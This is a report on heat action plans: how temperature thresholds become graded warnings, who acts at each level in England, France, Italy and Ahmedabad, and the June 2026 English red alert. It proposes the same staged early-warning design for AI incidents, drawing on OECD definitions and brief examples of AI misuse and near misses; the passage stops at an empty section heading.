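# Staged early-warning triggers for AI incidents, modelled on heat action plans

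## Background on heat action plans and AI incidents

A heat action plan is a government's standing plan for dangerous heat. It turns a weather forecast into a graded public warning and ties each grade to tasks that named agencies have accepted in advance, such as a hospital calling in extra staff or a city contacting elderly residents who live alone. Staged early-warning triggers for artificial intelligence (AI) would apply the same design to harm from AI systems. Companies and public agencies would agree beforehand on the observable conditions under which they would all move to a higher state of readiness together. Nobody appears to have published an AI plan on this model, so the case for applying lessons from heat to AI rests on analogy.

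### The summer of 2003

A few North American cities had heat plans in the 1990s, but most of Europe wrote its plans after the summer of 2003. *Death toll exceeded 70,000 in Europe during the summer of 2003* (Robine, Cheung and colleagues, 2008) compared daily death counts from 16 countries with the average for 1998–2002. It found 71,449 extra deaths between June and September in the 12 countries affected by the heat, nearly 45,000 of them in August. France had 15,251 more deaths than usual that August, a 37% increase. On 12 August, deaths in the Paris region were more than five times the expected number.

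The August peak in deaths was the third of the summer. Deaths had already jumped in mid-June, mainly in Italy and Croatia, and again between 16 and 21 July, from England to Switzerland. June and July together account for more than 21,000 of the extra deaths, yet Robine and colleagues found that the June peak went almost unnoticed and that only the Netherlands detected the July peak.

The August peak built up within days. *How emergency departments might alert for prehospital heat-related excess mortality?* puts the excess in France at 300 deaths on 4 August and 2,000 a day by 12 August. In their review for the French health minister, *Mission d'expertise et d'évaluation du système de santé pendant la canicule 2003*, Lalande, Legrain and colleagues (2003) concluded that the authorities had no convincing sign of a crisis until 6 August. France counted its deaths thoroughly, but through a slow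 system that served research and international comparison.

Medical journals had already described deadly heatwaves in Marseille in 1983 and Chicago in 1995, and the North American plans already had activation rules based on forecast temperature, duration and humidity, as well as deactivation rules. France had nothing comparable, except perhaps in Marseille. The national surveillance institute had a legal duty to alert the government to health threats, but Lalande and colleagues write that it mostly analysed events afterwards, and that in August it acted only when asked. According to a French Senate report, climate hazards were not on the institute's agenda. Within the health ministry, each directorate improvised its own emergency information system, unconnected to the others.

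France did have one relevant emergency plan, the *plan blanc*, which lets authorities recall hospital staff and mobilise private hospitals. It had no automatic trigger based on forecasts or hospital counts, and only one hospital director and one prefect (the state's representative in a department) activated it on their own initiative. The prime minister extended it to the Paris region on 13 August and to the whole country on the 14th, after the peak. Emergency departments cleared within a day, but the weather also cooled, so it is hard to tell how much the plan achieved.

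Lalande and colleagues concluded that heat kills so quickly that an alert issued after people have started dying comes too late to prevent many deaths. Saving lives therefore depends on anticipating the danger. This conclusion has shaped heat planning since.

A parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2004, and France launched its first national heatwave plan that summer (Euronews, 2024). The plan included a warning system that the health authorities built with Météo-France, the national weather service (Santé publique France, *The August 2003 heat wave*). Other countries followed, and by 2018, 35 of the 53 states in the European Region of the World Health Organization (WHO) had working plans, many of them regional (Martinez, Linares and colleagues, *Heat-health action plans in Europe*, 2019).

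Heat has continued to kill large numbers of people. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during the summer of 2022* (Ballester, Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues, 2023) estimated 61,672 heat-related deaths across 35 countries (95% confidence interval 37,643 to 86,807). It used a different method and covered more countries than the 2003 study, so the two totals do not show a trend. Nor do they measure how many deaths the plans prevent, which is harder to estimate.

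### What a heat action plan contains

WHO's Regional Office for Europe published its first guidance on heat action plans in 2008. In *Heat–health action plans*, Matthies, Bickler and colleagues advised governments to build on their existing emergency structures, because familiar chains of command work best in a crisis. WHO's second edition (2026) keeps the framework of eight core elements but renames and rearranges them.

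| Core element in 2026 | Counterpart in 2008 | New emphasis in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A lead body that coordinates agencies and directs the response | Clear mandates, accountability, funding beyond the hot season |
| Heat–health warning system | Accurate and timely alert systems | Local thresholds, graded levels, a tighter link between alerts and agreed actions |
| Populations at increased risk | Particular care for vulnerable groups | Practical ways of reaching people, beyond a list of who they are |
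| Communication | A heat-related health information plan | Timely messages that particular audiences can act on |
| Health system resilience | Preparedness of health and social care | Staff, data systems, supplies and continuity of service |
| Reducing heat exposure | Two elements: indoor heat, and long-term urban planning | One programme for homes, buildings and cities |
| Heat–health surveillance | Part of a joint element on surveillance and evaluation | Health and weather data together, fast enough to guide the response |
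| Monitoring, evaluation and learning | The rest of that joint element | A review cycle for every part of the plan |

The number of elements stayed at eight because WHO merged two old ones and split another. The split, which separated evaluation from surveillance, seems the more significant change. Many countries neglected both. WHO reports that only about half the countries in the Region routinely monitor heat-related illness and death. Evaluators have tended to study health outcomes and have paid less attention to whether agencies activated the plan on time or carried out its measures.

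Much of the rest of the 2026 edition is about putting plans into practice. In WHO's experience since 2008, plans protect people only when they "operate as a system, not as a document", so the new edition includes ready-made action briefs for hospitals, care homes, schools and employers, and a bank of public messages.

A heat warning system, which turns forecasts into graded warnings, is one of the eight elements of a heat action plan. Martinez and colleagues describe national efforts that, at their most basic, consist of heatwave warnings and an untargeted information campaign. A country can therefore have colour-coded heat alerts without having a heat action plan. WHO says that warnings alone do not reduce harm, and that they need agreed measures, services that are ready, and targeted help for the people most at risk. An action matrix links warnings to responses in a table that lists the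 minimum actions for each warning level, who is responsible for them, the deadlines, and the conditions for starting and stopping.

### From signal to review

WHO does not present its guidance as a chain of steps, but six of them run through it, in this order:

1. A signal suggests that harm may be coming. For heat this is usually a forecast of temperature, often combined with humidity or with how far the nights will cool.
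2. The signal meets a trigger, an observable condition that moves the plan to a given warning level. A warning level is one grade on a published scale, and each country has its own rules for setting it.
3. The warning level starts assigned actions. Each belongs to a responder, meaning an organisation with both the duty and the power to act.
4. A public message goes out with the level, the expected conditions, how long they will last and what people should do.
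5. Stand-down lowers or ends the warning level, by a rule that the agencies fixed in advance.
6. Review follows the event or the season. The agencies check whether warnings arrived in time and whether the actions happened, and they adjust the triggers before the next summer.

Lead time, the time between a warning and the harm it warns of, limits what responders can do in the third step. WHO suggests advance notice several days ahead and a formal warning 24 to 48 hours before the heat arrives. It also says each plan should name the institution that receives and confirms warnings at night, at weekends and on public holidays. This matters because a crisis can come when services are reduced. The French crisis came in August, when many family doctors were on holiday and hospitals had closed more beds than the central administration had planned.

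These six steps show where France failed in 2003. It had signals, in the temperature record and later in the emergency departments, but no warning level for them to trigger and no organisation that had to act when one was triggered.

### AI incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely shared vocabulary for harm from AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024) reviewed more than 30 standards, laws and frameworks before writing its definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. They define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human and other legally protected rights, or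 property, communities or the environment.

One example is a spying campaign used as a test case in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). A group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

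An AI hazard has the same definition except that the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Suppose a developer finds that its model has given a user real help towards a chemical or biological weapon. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer usually cannot see what the user does next. The event is a hazard as soon as it occurs and becomes an incident only if harm follows.

Perset and Aranda describe near misses as events that "could have led to an AI incident" and count them as hazards. In one case, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software into an account. Gomez and colleagues class this as a strong near miss because the actual harm was low and an attacker with the same access could have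 done far more. But a strict reader of the OECD definition could argue that exposing people's email addresses already violated their rights, which would make it an incident.

Grouping near misses with hazards is reasonable for a database, but a warning plan needs to distinguish them. A near miss is over and is useful for what people can learn from it about the next event, while other hazards may still be live, so someone can still act on them. The OECD also defines serious incidents and AI disasters, and legal definitions of a serious incident are narrower than the OECD's general term. These categories grade events by how much harm they did or could do, not by how soon the next harm may come, so they cannot serve as warning levels without further work.

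### Incident reporting and early warning

Authorities use incident reports to learn what has happened, usually after harm, so that they can investigate, enforce rules or spread the lessons. Early warnings reach people before the harm or while it is still growing, so that they can change what they do next. Most work on AI incidents so far concerns reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compares design choices such as who reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

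Gomez and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, also let developers wait, in most cases, until harm has occurred before reporting. No binding AI framework requires them to report near misses. A regulator that relies on reports of harm is in roughly the same position as the French health ministry in early August 2003, because its records, however careful, arrive too late to prevent the harm.

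Reporting can still serve as a warning if it is quick and somebody is required to act on it. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on cross-border disease, a country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. That notification also warns every other country that the disease may reach it.

### How the two hazards differ

Physics makes heat predictable, and French forecasters generally see a heatwave coming about a week ahead. Heat also returns every summer, which gives agencies regular practice, and researchers have measured how it relates to deaths. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* relates daily temperature to death rates across France from 1980 to 2002 and uses the resulting curve to estimate the heat deaths of August 2003. So far, no comparable model forecasts AI incidents, and they follow no season. Gomez and colleagues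 judge that there are too few recorded cases to establish a reliable baseline, let alone a curve that links a measurable signal to later harm.

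## How a temperature forecast becomes a warning level

Epidemiologists use years of records to estimate how deaths vary with temperature. Planners use that relationship to choose a trigger, and forecasters check the coming days against that trigger. Each step involves judgement, and countries with much the same science have adopted quite different rules.

### From daily deaths to a threshold

The work starts with two daily series for one city, deaths and temperature. Comparing hot days directly with cool ones would mislead, because deaths also vary with the season, the day of the week and slow changes in the population. Epidemiologists therefore fit a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of temperature while holding the other influences constant. Masselot, Chebana and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning approaches to identify thresholds in a heat-health warning system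 context*, give its general form, which for daily deaths is usually:

log E(Y) = β₀ + f(X) + γC

Y is the number of deaths on a given day and E(Y) is its expected value. X is the temperature, and f is a flexible curve fitted to the data. C stands for the other influences, γ for their strength and β₀ for a constant. Because the model uses the logarithm of expected deaths, the effect of temperature multiplies expected deaths instead of adding to them. The relative risk (RR) is this multiple compared with a day at a reference temperature. Many studies use the minimum mortality temperature, where the curve is lowest, as the reference. RR is 1 there and rises as the temperature gets colder or hotter.

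From RR it is a short step to the attributable fraction, the share of a hot day's deaths that would not have occurred at the reference temperature:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

An RR of 1.5 means 50% more deaths than at the reference temperature. If a city would normally have 100 deaths and has 150, heat accounts for 50 of the 150, so the attributable fraction is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The RR can also be calculated from the attributable fraction. *Canicules* (Santé publique France, 2026) attributes 12.4% of deaths during France's 2025 heatwaves to heat, which implies an average RR of about 1.14.

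Planners cannot tell from the curve of risk against temperature alone where warnings should start. Santé publique France's *Températures extrêmes et santé* (2026) includes such a curve for 18 French cities between 1970 and 2015. It is continuous, with no temperature below which heat is free of risk, and it climbs very steeply at the hot end. Moderately hot days kill more people in total than extreme ones because there are many more of them, so people will die of heat on days below any threshold planners choose. From 2014 to 2025, France's official heatwaves covered 4% of summer days and accounted for about 30% of the more than 47,000 heat deaths. A threshold therefore marks the days on which planners think an emergency response is worthwhile, and other measures have to reduce the risk on the remaining days.

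One way to choose the threshold is to replace the smooth curve with two straight segments and use the point where they meet, above which risk climbs faster. Planners can then test the threshold against past summers. Suppose a city's records contain ten days of unusually high mortality, and a proposed threshold would have produced 16 alerts, eight of them on those days. Its sensitivity, the share of high-mortality days with an alert, is 80%. Its precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that fell on high-mortality days, here 50%. A higher threshold would give fewer false alerts but would probably miss more high-mortality days. Masselot and colleagues combine the two measures in an F-score, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.62 in this example.

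Masselot and colleagues criticise how governments have chosen thresholds. Belgium used a high percentile of temperature, and France and Quebec relied on a few past events, often with little statistical evidence for the choice. Estimating a curve and then picking a point on it also combines the uncertainty of both steps. Masselot and colleagues tried four methods that search for the threshold directly. The most reliable starts with all the summer days on record and repeatedly discards a portion of the coolest. At each step, it uses whichever temperature measure leaves the steepest rise in deaths among the remaining days. It then sets the threshold at the cut where that risk increases most. On simulated data and records from Montreal, the new methods predicted dangerous days better than the existing thresholds did. These tests did not measure how many more lives a better threshold would save.

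### Five national rules

To calculate France's thresholds in 2004, researchers compared deaths in 14 cities from 1973 to 2003 with several temperature measures, with and without humidity. A pair of three-day averages, one of daily minimum temperatures and one of daily maximums, best balanced catching dangerous days with avoiding false alerts. The researchers set the thresholds at temperatures where deaths had been at least 50% above normal in the largest urban areas and 100% above normal in other large cities.

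In the 14 cities, these thresholds fell close to the 99.5th percentile of the averages, a value that only one day in 200 exceeded. Planners then applied that percentile to every other département, the administrative area that a prefect heads. Marseille and Lyon consequently have higher thresholds than Rennes, where people are used to milder summers. On a summer day, the French procedure runs as follows:

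1. Forecasters calculate the two averages for each département. According to *Fiche 7 Principes généraux de vigilance et alerte canicule* (2020), a French guidance sheet, the value for a given day averages that day and the next two, so it already contains a forecast.
2. They estimate the probability that both averages will reach their local thresholds together. One very hot afternoon followed by a cool night is unlikely to be enough.
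3. Officials consider aggravating factors, such as humidity, heat early in the season, air pollution, large gatherings or an epidemic. Météo-France adds its knowledge of local weather and its confidence in the forecast.
4. The département receives a colour. Yellow covers persistent heat below the thresholds, or a peak of one or two days. Orange means that the averages exceed the thresholds. Red means a heatwave of exceptional length and intensity, which Santé publique France defines in words and not by a second pair of numbers.

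Germany bases its heat warnings on perceived temperature, an index that combines air temperature with humidity, wind and sunshine to approximate how hot it feels. According to WHO, the German Weather Service warns of strong heat stress when perceived temperature exceeds about 32 °C and homes will not cool enough overnight. Above 38 °C it warns of extreme heat stress. The calculation also allows for seasonal acclimatisation, since people cope less well with heat before they are used to it.

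In Italy, each warning level corresponds to an expected effect on mortality. A national centre has estimated how mortality in each regional capital rises with maximum apparent temperature, another measure of how hot it feels. The temperature that triggers a given level therefore differs between cities, changes over the summer and depends on how many hot days have come in a row.

Spain's health ministry divides the country into zones and gives each one a daily risk level from 0 to 3. Its algorithm uses the forecast maximum temperature, the length of the hot spell and a risk factor for the zone.

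Switzerland has the simplest rule of the five. Its warning levels depend only on the daily mean temperature, according to natural-hazards.ch, the Swiss government's hazard portal. A level 2 warning requires a mean of at least 25 °C for one or two days, level 3 requires the same for three consecutive days, and level 4 requires at least 27 °C for three consecutive days. These thresholds apply throughout the country.

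Until 2020 the Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, based its warnings on a heat index instead of the daily mean temperature. MeteoSwiss' *Heat warnings* explains that it switched because researchers at the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute found a strong correlation between the daily mean and deaths, while humidity in the Swiss climate affected well-being but not mortality. The mean also captures warm nights, which give the body less chance to recover. MeteoSwiss added level 2 when it made the change, because even a single hot day can be dangerous.

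### The Swiss rule applied to seven days

Suppose a week has daily mean temperatures of 24.5, 25.3, 26.1, 27.2, 27.4, 27.1 and 24.0 °C. Days 2 to 6 all reach 25 °C, so they meet the condition for level 3. Days 4 to 6 also reach 27 °C, which is just long enough for level 4. For each day, the table shows the highest level whose condition that day helps to meet, and the level officials could have justified from temperatures measured by the end of that day.

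| Day | Daily mean | Level with an accurate forecast | Level from measurements alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 °C | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25.3 °C | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 26.1 °C | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 27.2 °C | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 27.4 °C | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 27.1 °C | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 24.0 °C | 1 | 1 |

A rule that requires three hot days can only work as a warning if someone predicts the second and third. Without a forecast, the plan reaches level 4 at the end of day 6, when the dangerous heat is over.

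Under a fixed rule, a small difference in temperature can also change the warning level. If day 6 had averaged 26.9 °C, only two days would have reached 27 °C and the whole spell would have stayed at level 3, even though a difference of 0.2 °C hardly changes the danger to anyone's health.

### England's matrix of likelihood and impact

England stopped using fixed temperature triggers for its heat-health alerts in June 2023. The UK Health Security Agency, which issues the alerts with the Met Office, the national weather service, had previously based them on the probability of reaching a set temperature. Officials from the two bodies now jointly assess how serious the effects on health could be and how likely those effects are. They plot impact against likelihood on a grid, and the position determines whether the alert is yellow, amber or red.

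Temperature still guides the assessment. The June 2024 edition of UKHSA's *User guide Weather-health alerting system* links each impact level to a rise in deaths and a range of daytime maximums, combined with a night among the warmest 5% of summer nights. The third column below gives the rise in deaths as an attributable fraction.

| Impact | Rise in deaths | Attributable fraction | Daytime maximum, London | Daytime maximum, other regions |
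|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | – | – | below 28 °C | below 27 °C |
| Low | 10% | 9% | 28–31.9 °C | 27–29.9 °C |
| Medium | 20% | 17% | 32–39.9 °C | 30–37 °C |
| High | 50% | 33% | 40 °C or more | 38 °C or more |

Officials also weigh how long the heat will last, how many regions it will affect, whether wildfires or air pollution will make it worse, and what resources are available. The list includes "significant political or media interest", which may affect the response but does not affect how dangerous the heat is.

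Because the colour combines two judgements, the same colour can describe very different situations. A yellow alert may mean that fairly ordinary heat will probably harm frail people and few others, or that much worse heat is possible but the forecast is still uncertain. For example, if there is a small chance of 39 °C in the Midlands in several days' time, officials can issue a yellow alert now and raise it as their confidence grows. This early warning is useful to hospitals only if they read more than the colour, so UKHSA asks users to review every alert in full.

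Warning colours are not equivalent across countries. France's orange thresholds mark temperatures at which deaths once rose by at least 50%, whereas England's low impact level begins at a 10% rise. Within England, the Met Office's separate extreme heat warnings start at amber, while UKHSA also issues yellow alerts. UKHSA's *What is the difference between Weather-Health Alerts and Severe Weather Warnings?* (2026) explains that the agency's yellow alerts are for particularly vulnerable people, for whom hospitals and care homes must act before the general public is at much risk.

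### Thresholds from health data or from weather alone

An impact-based threshold is set at the level where harm is known to rise. A purely meteorological threshold, which WHO calls hazard-based, is a fixed weather value. WHO classes Italy and Spain as impact-based and Switzerland as hazard-based, but the division is not strict, because Swiss mortality research shaped the choice of daily mean temperature as the measure.

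One reason to use health data is that the same temperature does more harm in some places than in others. If France used Marseille's threshold in Rennes, people there would be dying well before the alert. Rennes's threshold would put Marseille on alert for much of the summer, in heat that its residents handle fairly well. A hospital manager can also do more with a forecast of extra ambulance calls and overheated wards than with a forecast of 33 °C, and UKHSA reports that users of the English alerts had consistently asked for this kind of information.

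Weather-only thresholds can be used in countries without long, reliable death records, and in small towns that may have too few deaths for anyone to estimate a stable curve relating deaths to temperature. Anyone with the forecast can apply the Swiss rule and get the same answer as MeteoSwiss, so a wrong or late warning is easy to spot. The flexibility of the English system may well produce better alerts, but outsiders can't check them in the same way because each decision depends on a dozen considerations with no published weights.

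WHO accepts that the way thresholds are set will depend on the available data, but it wants health evidence behind every threshold. France's method is a sensible compromise for places with patchy data. France measured the harm directly in 14 cities and used weather records to extend the result to the rest of the country. This assumes that people in the other départements react to heat that is rare for their area much as people in those cities did.

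### Lead time

Heat starts to increase illness and deaths less than 24 hours after exposure, and the effect on deaths can last another three to ten days. Hospital data cannot replace a forecast. Santé publique France finds that trends in emergency care do not predict trends in deaths. During the 2025 heatwaves, heatstroke, dehydration and low blood sodium made up 0.8% of emergency department visits with a recorded diagnosis, while heat accounted for 12.4% of deaths.

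France's national heatwave plan of June 2024, published in the Bulletin officiel, requires authorities to alert responders using the week or so of notice that forecasts provide. Formal warnings come much later, typically within WHO's window of 24 to 48 hours before the heat. Germany issues them for the current day and the next, and gives less formal notice several days ahead. In June 2026, Swissinfo reported that MeteoSwiss had announced a level 3 warning on a Wednesday for Thursday lunchtime.

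The formal warning comes late because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. In the Swiss example, a mean of 27.1 °C on day 6 makes the difference between levels 3 and 4, and a forecaster cannot be sure of the temperature to a tenth of a degree five days ahead. An agency that warns early will raise more false alarms, which cause problems of their own, but one that waits for certainty leaves responders with less time.

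Planners can ease this trade-off by adjusting the lead time to each measure. WHO says that the lead time a plan needs depends on what responders have to do. Checking staff rotas a week ahead wastes little effort if the heat never comes, so a rough forecast is good enough, but cancelling a public event calls for more confidence. In England, UKHSA issues a planning outlook separately from its alerts. The outlook comes out every Monday and Friday in summer and covers the next five days, days 6 to 15 and days 16 to 30. UKHSA reserves alerts for episodes that it has assessed in detail. Its *Adverse Weather and Health Plan* for 2026–27 also includes a commitment to publish a five-day view of the alert situation.

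### Why thresholds need recalibrating

A threshold reflects how one population responded to heat during one period, but populations and climates change. Santé publique France estimates that Paris could expect a heatwave as deadly as that of 2003 once in 100 years in the climate of the 2000s, once in 18 years in the climate of the 2020s, and once in four years with 2 °C of global warming. A temperature that was exceptional when planners chose a threshold may now recur every few summers.

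A population that grows older, poorer or more isolated becomes more vulnerable and may need warnings at lower temperatures. Better housing and habits make it less vulnerable. In France, the risk of death at a given hot temperature seems to have fallen between the 1970s and the 2010s. Santé publique France credits improved economic and social conditions, and probably the prevention work that began in 2004.

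Vulnerability also changes within a summer. North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) revised its heat alerts for the 2025 season. It grouped counties with similar climates into eight regions and set lower thresholds from 1 May to 21 June, before people's bodies have adjusted to the heat.

The French thresholds are still based on deaths from 1973 to 2003. In March 2026, Santé publique France recommended keeping the alert system as it is for now, saying it meets WHO's criteria, but planned to study possible changes to the thresholds that year.

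Newer data may not give better thresholds. If France recalculated the 99.5th percentile from recent, hotter summers, the thresholds would rise even if people had become no better at coping with heat. If the heat plan has saved lives, recent death records also make alert days look safer than they would be without the plan. A planner who raised the threshold for that reason would remove protection from days when it had been working. Death records from before 2004 avoid this distortion because France had no national plan then, but they describe the population of more than twenty years ago.

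## Who does what at each heat warning level

A threshold determines when a heat action plan starts. Planners set out what happens next before the summer, in an action matrix that lists the tasks at each warning level and a decision pathway that names the people who set the level, pass it on, end it, and cover nights and weekends. England is a useful case to follow in detail because UKHSA publishes most of its arrangements and used its highest level in June 2026.

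### England's action matrix

In England, UKHSA publishes separate action cards for different kinds of organisation rather than a single table of tasks. Each card lists what to do at yellow, amber and red. The table below shows the main tasks that each level adds, combining three cards: the *Heat-Health Alert action card for national government*, the *Heat-Health Alert action card for commissioners* (the councils and NHS bodies that plan and pay for care), and the *Heat-Health Alert summary action card for care homes*.

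| Level | National government | Councils and NHS commissioners | Care homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | UKHSA sends the alert and publishes advice; the health department tells other departments; NHS England holds health services to account for preparing | Assess local risk; send messages to vulnerable groups; check that organisers of large events have considered heat | Check that staff have seen the alert; check thermometers; keep some rooms below 26 °C; review the frailest residents; assess staffing |
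| Amber | NHS England arranges help between services when local ones ask for it; the Met Office may add its own extreme heat warning | Activate hot weather plans; issue media alerts; help organisations cut unnecessary travel; mobilise volunteers | Follow the home's hot weather plan; monitor the temperature of residents at risk and of their surroundings |
| Red | The Cabinet Office coordinates a national emergency response | Follow local emergency plans and report into local and national coordination | Actively monitor every resident; check that staff are keeping rooms cool |

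A care home's action card lists ten tasks at yellow, then adds three at amber and two at red. The *Heat-Health Alert summary action card for hospitals and healthcare settings* follows the same pattern. This suits yellow alerts, which are meant for frail people, but a manager who treats them as routine will still have those ten tasks to do when an amber alert begins.

WHO's model action matrix includes deadlines and stop conditions, but the English cards have neither. A manager can see that staff should check the thermometers during a yellow alert, but not by what time. The cards for commissioners and national government describe their actions as "illustrative" and leave organisations to write their own plans. This makes some sense, because a care home with twelve residents and a London teaching hospital cannot work to the same timetable. But it also makes failure hard to spot, since a home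 that does half the list has missed no deadline and broken no rule on the card.

### Who decides, and who passes the warning on

UKHSA's extreme events team and Met Office forecasters decide together on yellow and amber alerts. Under the *Adverse Weather and Health Plan*, they meet at least once a week during the alert season to discuss whether to raise the level. Before a red alert, the COBR Unit, the Cabinet Office team that runs the government's emergency response, coordinates an assessment across departments. Heat that severe can close railways and cut off power, which a health agency doesn't control.

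UKHSA (2026) circulated a briefing note for a yellow alert, the lowest level, that began on 22 May. The agency's strategic response director, a regional deputy director and a senior communications manager authorised the note. It names no incident lead. The alert began before the official season opens on 1 June because the forecast already met the thresholds for harm.

Once UKHSA has issued an alert, it travels by two main routes:

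- **To a hospital:** UKHSA tells NHS England's national team, which tells its regional teams. They tell the integrated care boards, which plan NHS services for each area, and the boards tell the hospitals.
- **To a care home:** UKHSA tells the local council, and the council tells the home.

The hospital route has four handovers and the care home route has two. As a backup, anyone can sign up to get the alerts directly by email. More than 43,000 people and organisations have done so, compared with about 7,000 under the previous system. The plan also makes local resilience forums, which bring together councils, the NHS and the emergency services, responsible for auditing whether alerts arrive. It singles out independent care homes for particular attention.

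The plan makes NHS England's regional teams and the integrated care boards jointly responsible for reaching every provider of NHS-funded care at night and on weekends. The appendix that sets out the two routes gives councils no such duty, although they are the formal route to residential homes. Many councils presumably have a duty officer anyway, but the plan does not guarantee it.

Each heat alert in England has an end time and lapses then unless UKHSA and the Met Office extend it. They keep reviewing the forecast and adjust the alert if it changes, but they don't follow a fixed rule for standing down. This works reasonably well for the heat itself, because forecasters can usually predict when a hot spell will end. It works less well for the health effects, because deaths can stay high for days after the temperature drops. None of the three cards in the table includes tasks for that period.

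### The red alert of June 2026

The alert itself left a clear trail, because UKHSA published each change and other organisations repeated it:

- **Thursday 18 June.** UKHSA announced its third amber alert of the year, according to The Care Home Environment's *Care providers urged to prepare for second ever red heat alert* (2026). It covered London, the South East, the South West and the East of England.
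- **Saturday 20 June.** In an update that afternoon, UKHSA (2026) extended the amber alert to the East and West Midlands from Monday morning and put the three northern regions on yellow.
- **Monday 22 June.** UKHSA issued a red alert for the six amber regions, from 1am on Wednesday to 11pm on Thursday, and raised the north to amber.
- **Thursday 25 June.** By late afternoon, the website of Hampshire and Isle of Wight Healthcare (2026), an NHS trust, showed the South East's red alert ending at 11pm on Friday, a day later than first announced.

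The alert level rose in steps, one of them on a Saturday, so the national part of the system was evidently operating at the weekend. The red alert gave one to two days' notice, in line with WHO's advice. Organisations in the south had longer to prepare because they had been on amber since the previous week.

Temperature alone may not have justified a red alert. *Strengthening England's Heat Resilience* (Khosravi, Assan and Madani, 2026) gives the month's peak as a provisional 37.7 °C at Lingwood in Norfolk, a record for June. That is just below the temperature at which high impact starts outside London in UKHSA's *User guide*. The forecast may have been slightly hotter than the actual weather, or other factors may have decided it. A notice from Arun District Council in Sussex, *A red heat-health alert issued in the South East* (2026), mentioned high humidity and very warm nights.

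The warning reached health and care organisations quickly. Oxford's hospital trust posted it on the Monday, in *Red heat-health alert issued by UKHSA* (2026). The Care Provider Alliance, an umbrella body for care providers, relayed it in *UKHSA issues red heat-health alerts across England* (2026). The Hampshire trust's page gave the start as 9am on Wednesday, eight hours later than in the original announcement, either by mistake or because UKHSA had reissued the alert. These online notices do not prove that night staff on the wards knew about the alert.

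The action card sets out what a care home should have done next. A manager in Hampshire should have worked through the yellow and amber tasks by the weekend. When the alert turned red, the home should have extended close monitoring from the frailest residents to all residents, and the manager should have checked that the cool rooms were still below 26 °C. The public notices do not record whether homes took these steps.

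Euronews reported on 22 June, before the red period began, that a UK hospital had declared a critical incident (*UK hospital declared critical incident as heatwave drives surge in demand*, 2026). This is the NHS term for disruption so serious that a hospital may be unable to deliver essential services. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Revealed*, found that every ambulance service in England had some of its busiest days ever during the June heatwave.

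An amber alert means that the whole health service is likely to feel the effects of the heat, so a surge in demand under amber was expected and doesn't mean the red alert came too late. But the hospital's declaration shows that local managers need the authority to escalate on their own evidence, without waiting for the national alert level to change.

### Work before and after a warning

Much of what happens during an alert depends on work done in the months before. Under the cards, national bodies and commissioners should test their alert systems and update their contact lists before the summer, and staff should know their local plans by 1 June. Councils can build a register of the most vulnerable residents and sign agreements to share data with other services. UKHSA runs a national heat exercise every year, along with a webinar for local organisations.

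Most of this takes longer than the day or two between a red alert and the heat. A council that wants to phone its frailest residents just before a heatwave needs a list of them, and it may need the local NHS to have agreed long before to share their names.

UKHSA has committed to surveying users after every amber and red alert. It published its *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) on 30 July, about five weeks after the red alert ended. In November, UKHSA (2026) put the summer's total at 5,258 heat-associated deaths.

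The lessons may take longer to reach hospitals and care homes. UKHSA plans to create a page this year where emergency planners can share what they have learned. But it last updated its cards for hospitals and care homes in 2024, and its guidance page, *Heat-Health Alerting system*, lists the next review for 2029. Unless UKHSA revises the cards early, care homes could spend three more summers using ones written before the June 2026 alert.

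### How France, Italy and Ahmedabad divide the work

In France, Météo-France publishes the warning colour for each département, and the prefect decides whether to activate the emergency measures, with advice from the regional health agency. A law of June 2004 requires every mayor to keep a register of elderly and disabled people who live at home and have asked to be on it. When the prefect activates the plan, the mayor's staff contact the people on the register. Care homes have their own emergency plan, the *plan bleu*, and must provide a cooled room.

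This arrangement gives French officials the trigger they lacked in 2003. Its weak point is that the register is voluntary, so it can miss the most isolated people, who may have no relative or neighbour to suggest that they sign up.

Italy relies more heavily on its health service. A national bulletin gives each of 27 cities a level from 0 to 3 for the next few days. Level 2 means the heat is dangerous mainly to frail people, and level 3 means a heatwave that could also harm healthy people. Family doctors monitor patients they have identified as vulnerable. At the upper levels, hospitals may keep beds free and move high-risk patients to air-conditioned wards, though the measures vary because the regions run the health service. In July 2023, the health ministry asked regions to introduce a "heat code", a separate route through emergency departments for people with heat illness.

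Ahmedabad, a city of several million people in western India, adopted its heat action plan in 2013. One coordinating officer in the city government, known as the nodal officer, receives the forecast and activates the alert. The officer then notifies the hospitals, the ambulance service, the city's health centres, the labour department and the press office, each of which has its own list of tasks. The officer also tells them when the alert is over.

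Naming one officer makes it clear who starts and ends an alert, a decision the English system leaves to joint judgement. It also makes the whole plan depend on that officer, so the city needs a deputy who can take over at night or during an illness. Other places in India have also written detailed task lists. In Kishtwar, a mountainous northern district, each department has standing procedures for jobs such as opening cooling centres and distributing water.

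| | Who activates the response | Who reaches people at risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | UKHSA and the Met Office, with the Cabinet Office at red | Councils, care homes and the NHS | Local tasks are suggestions |
| France | The prefect | Mayors, using a register | The register is voluntary |
| Italy | Regional and local health services, using a national bulletin | Family doctors and hospitals | Measures vary by region |
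| Ahmedabad | The nodal officer | City departments and health centres | Reliance on one person |

### Where plans break down

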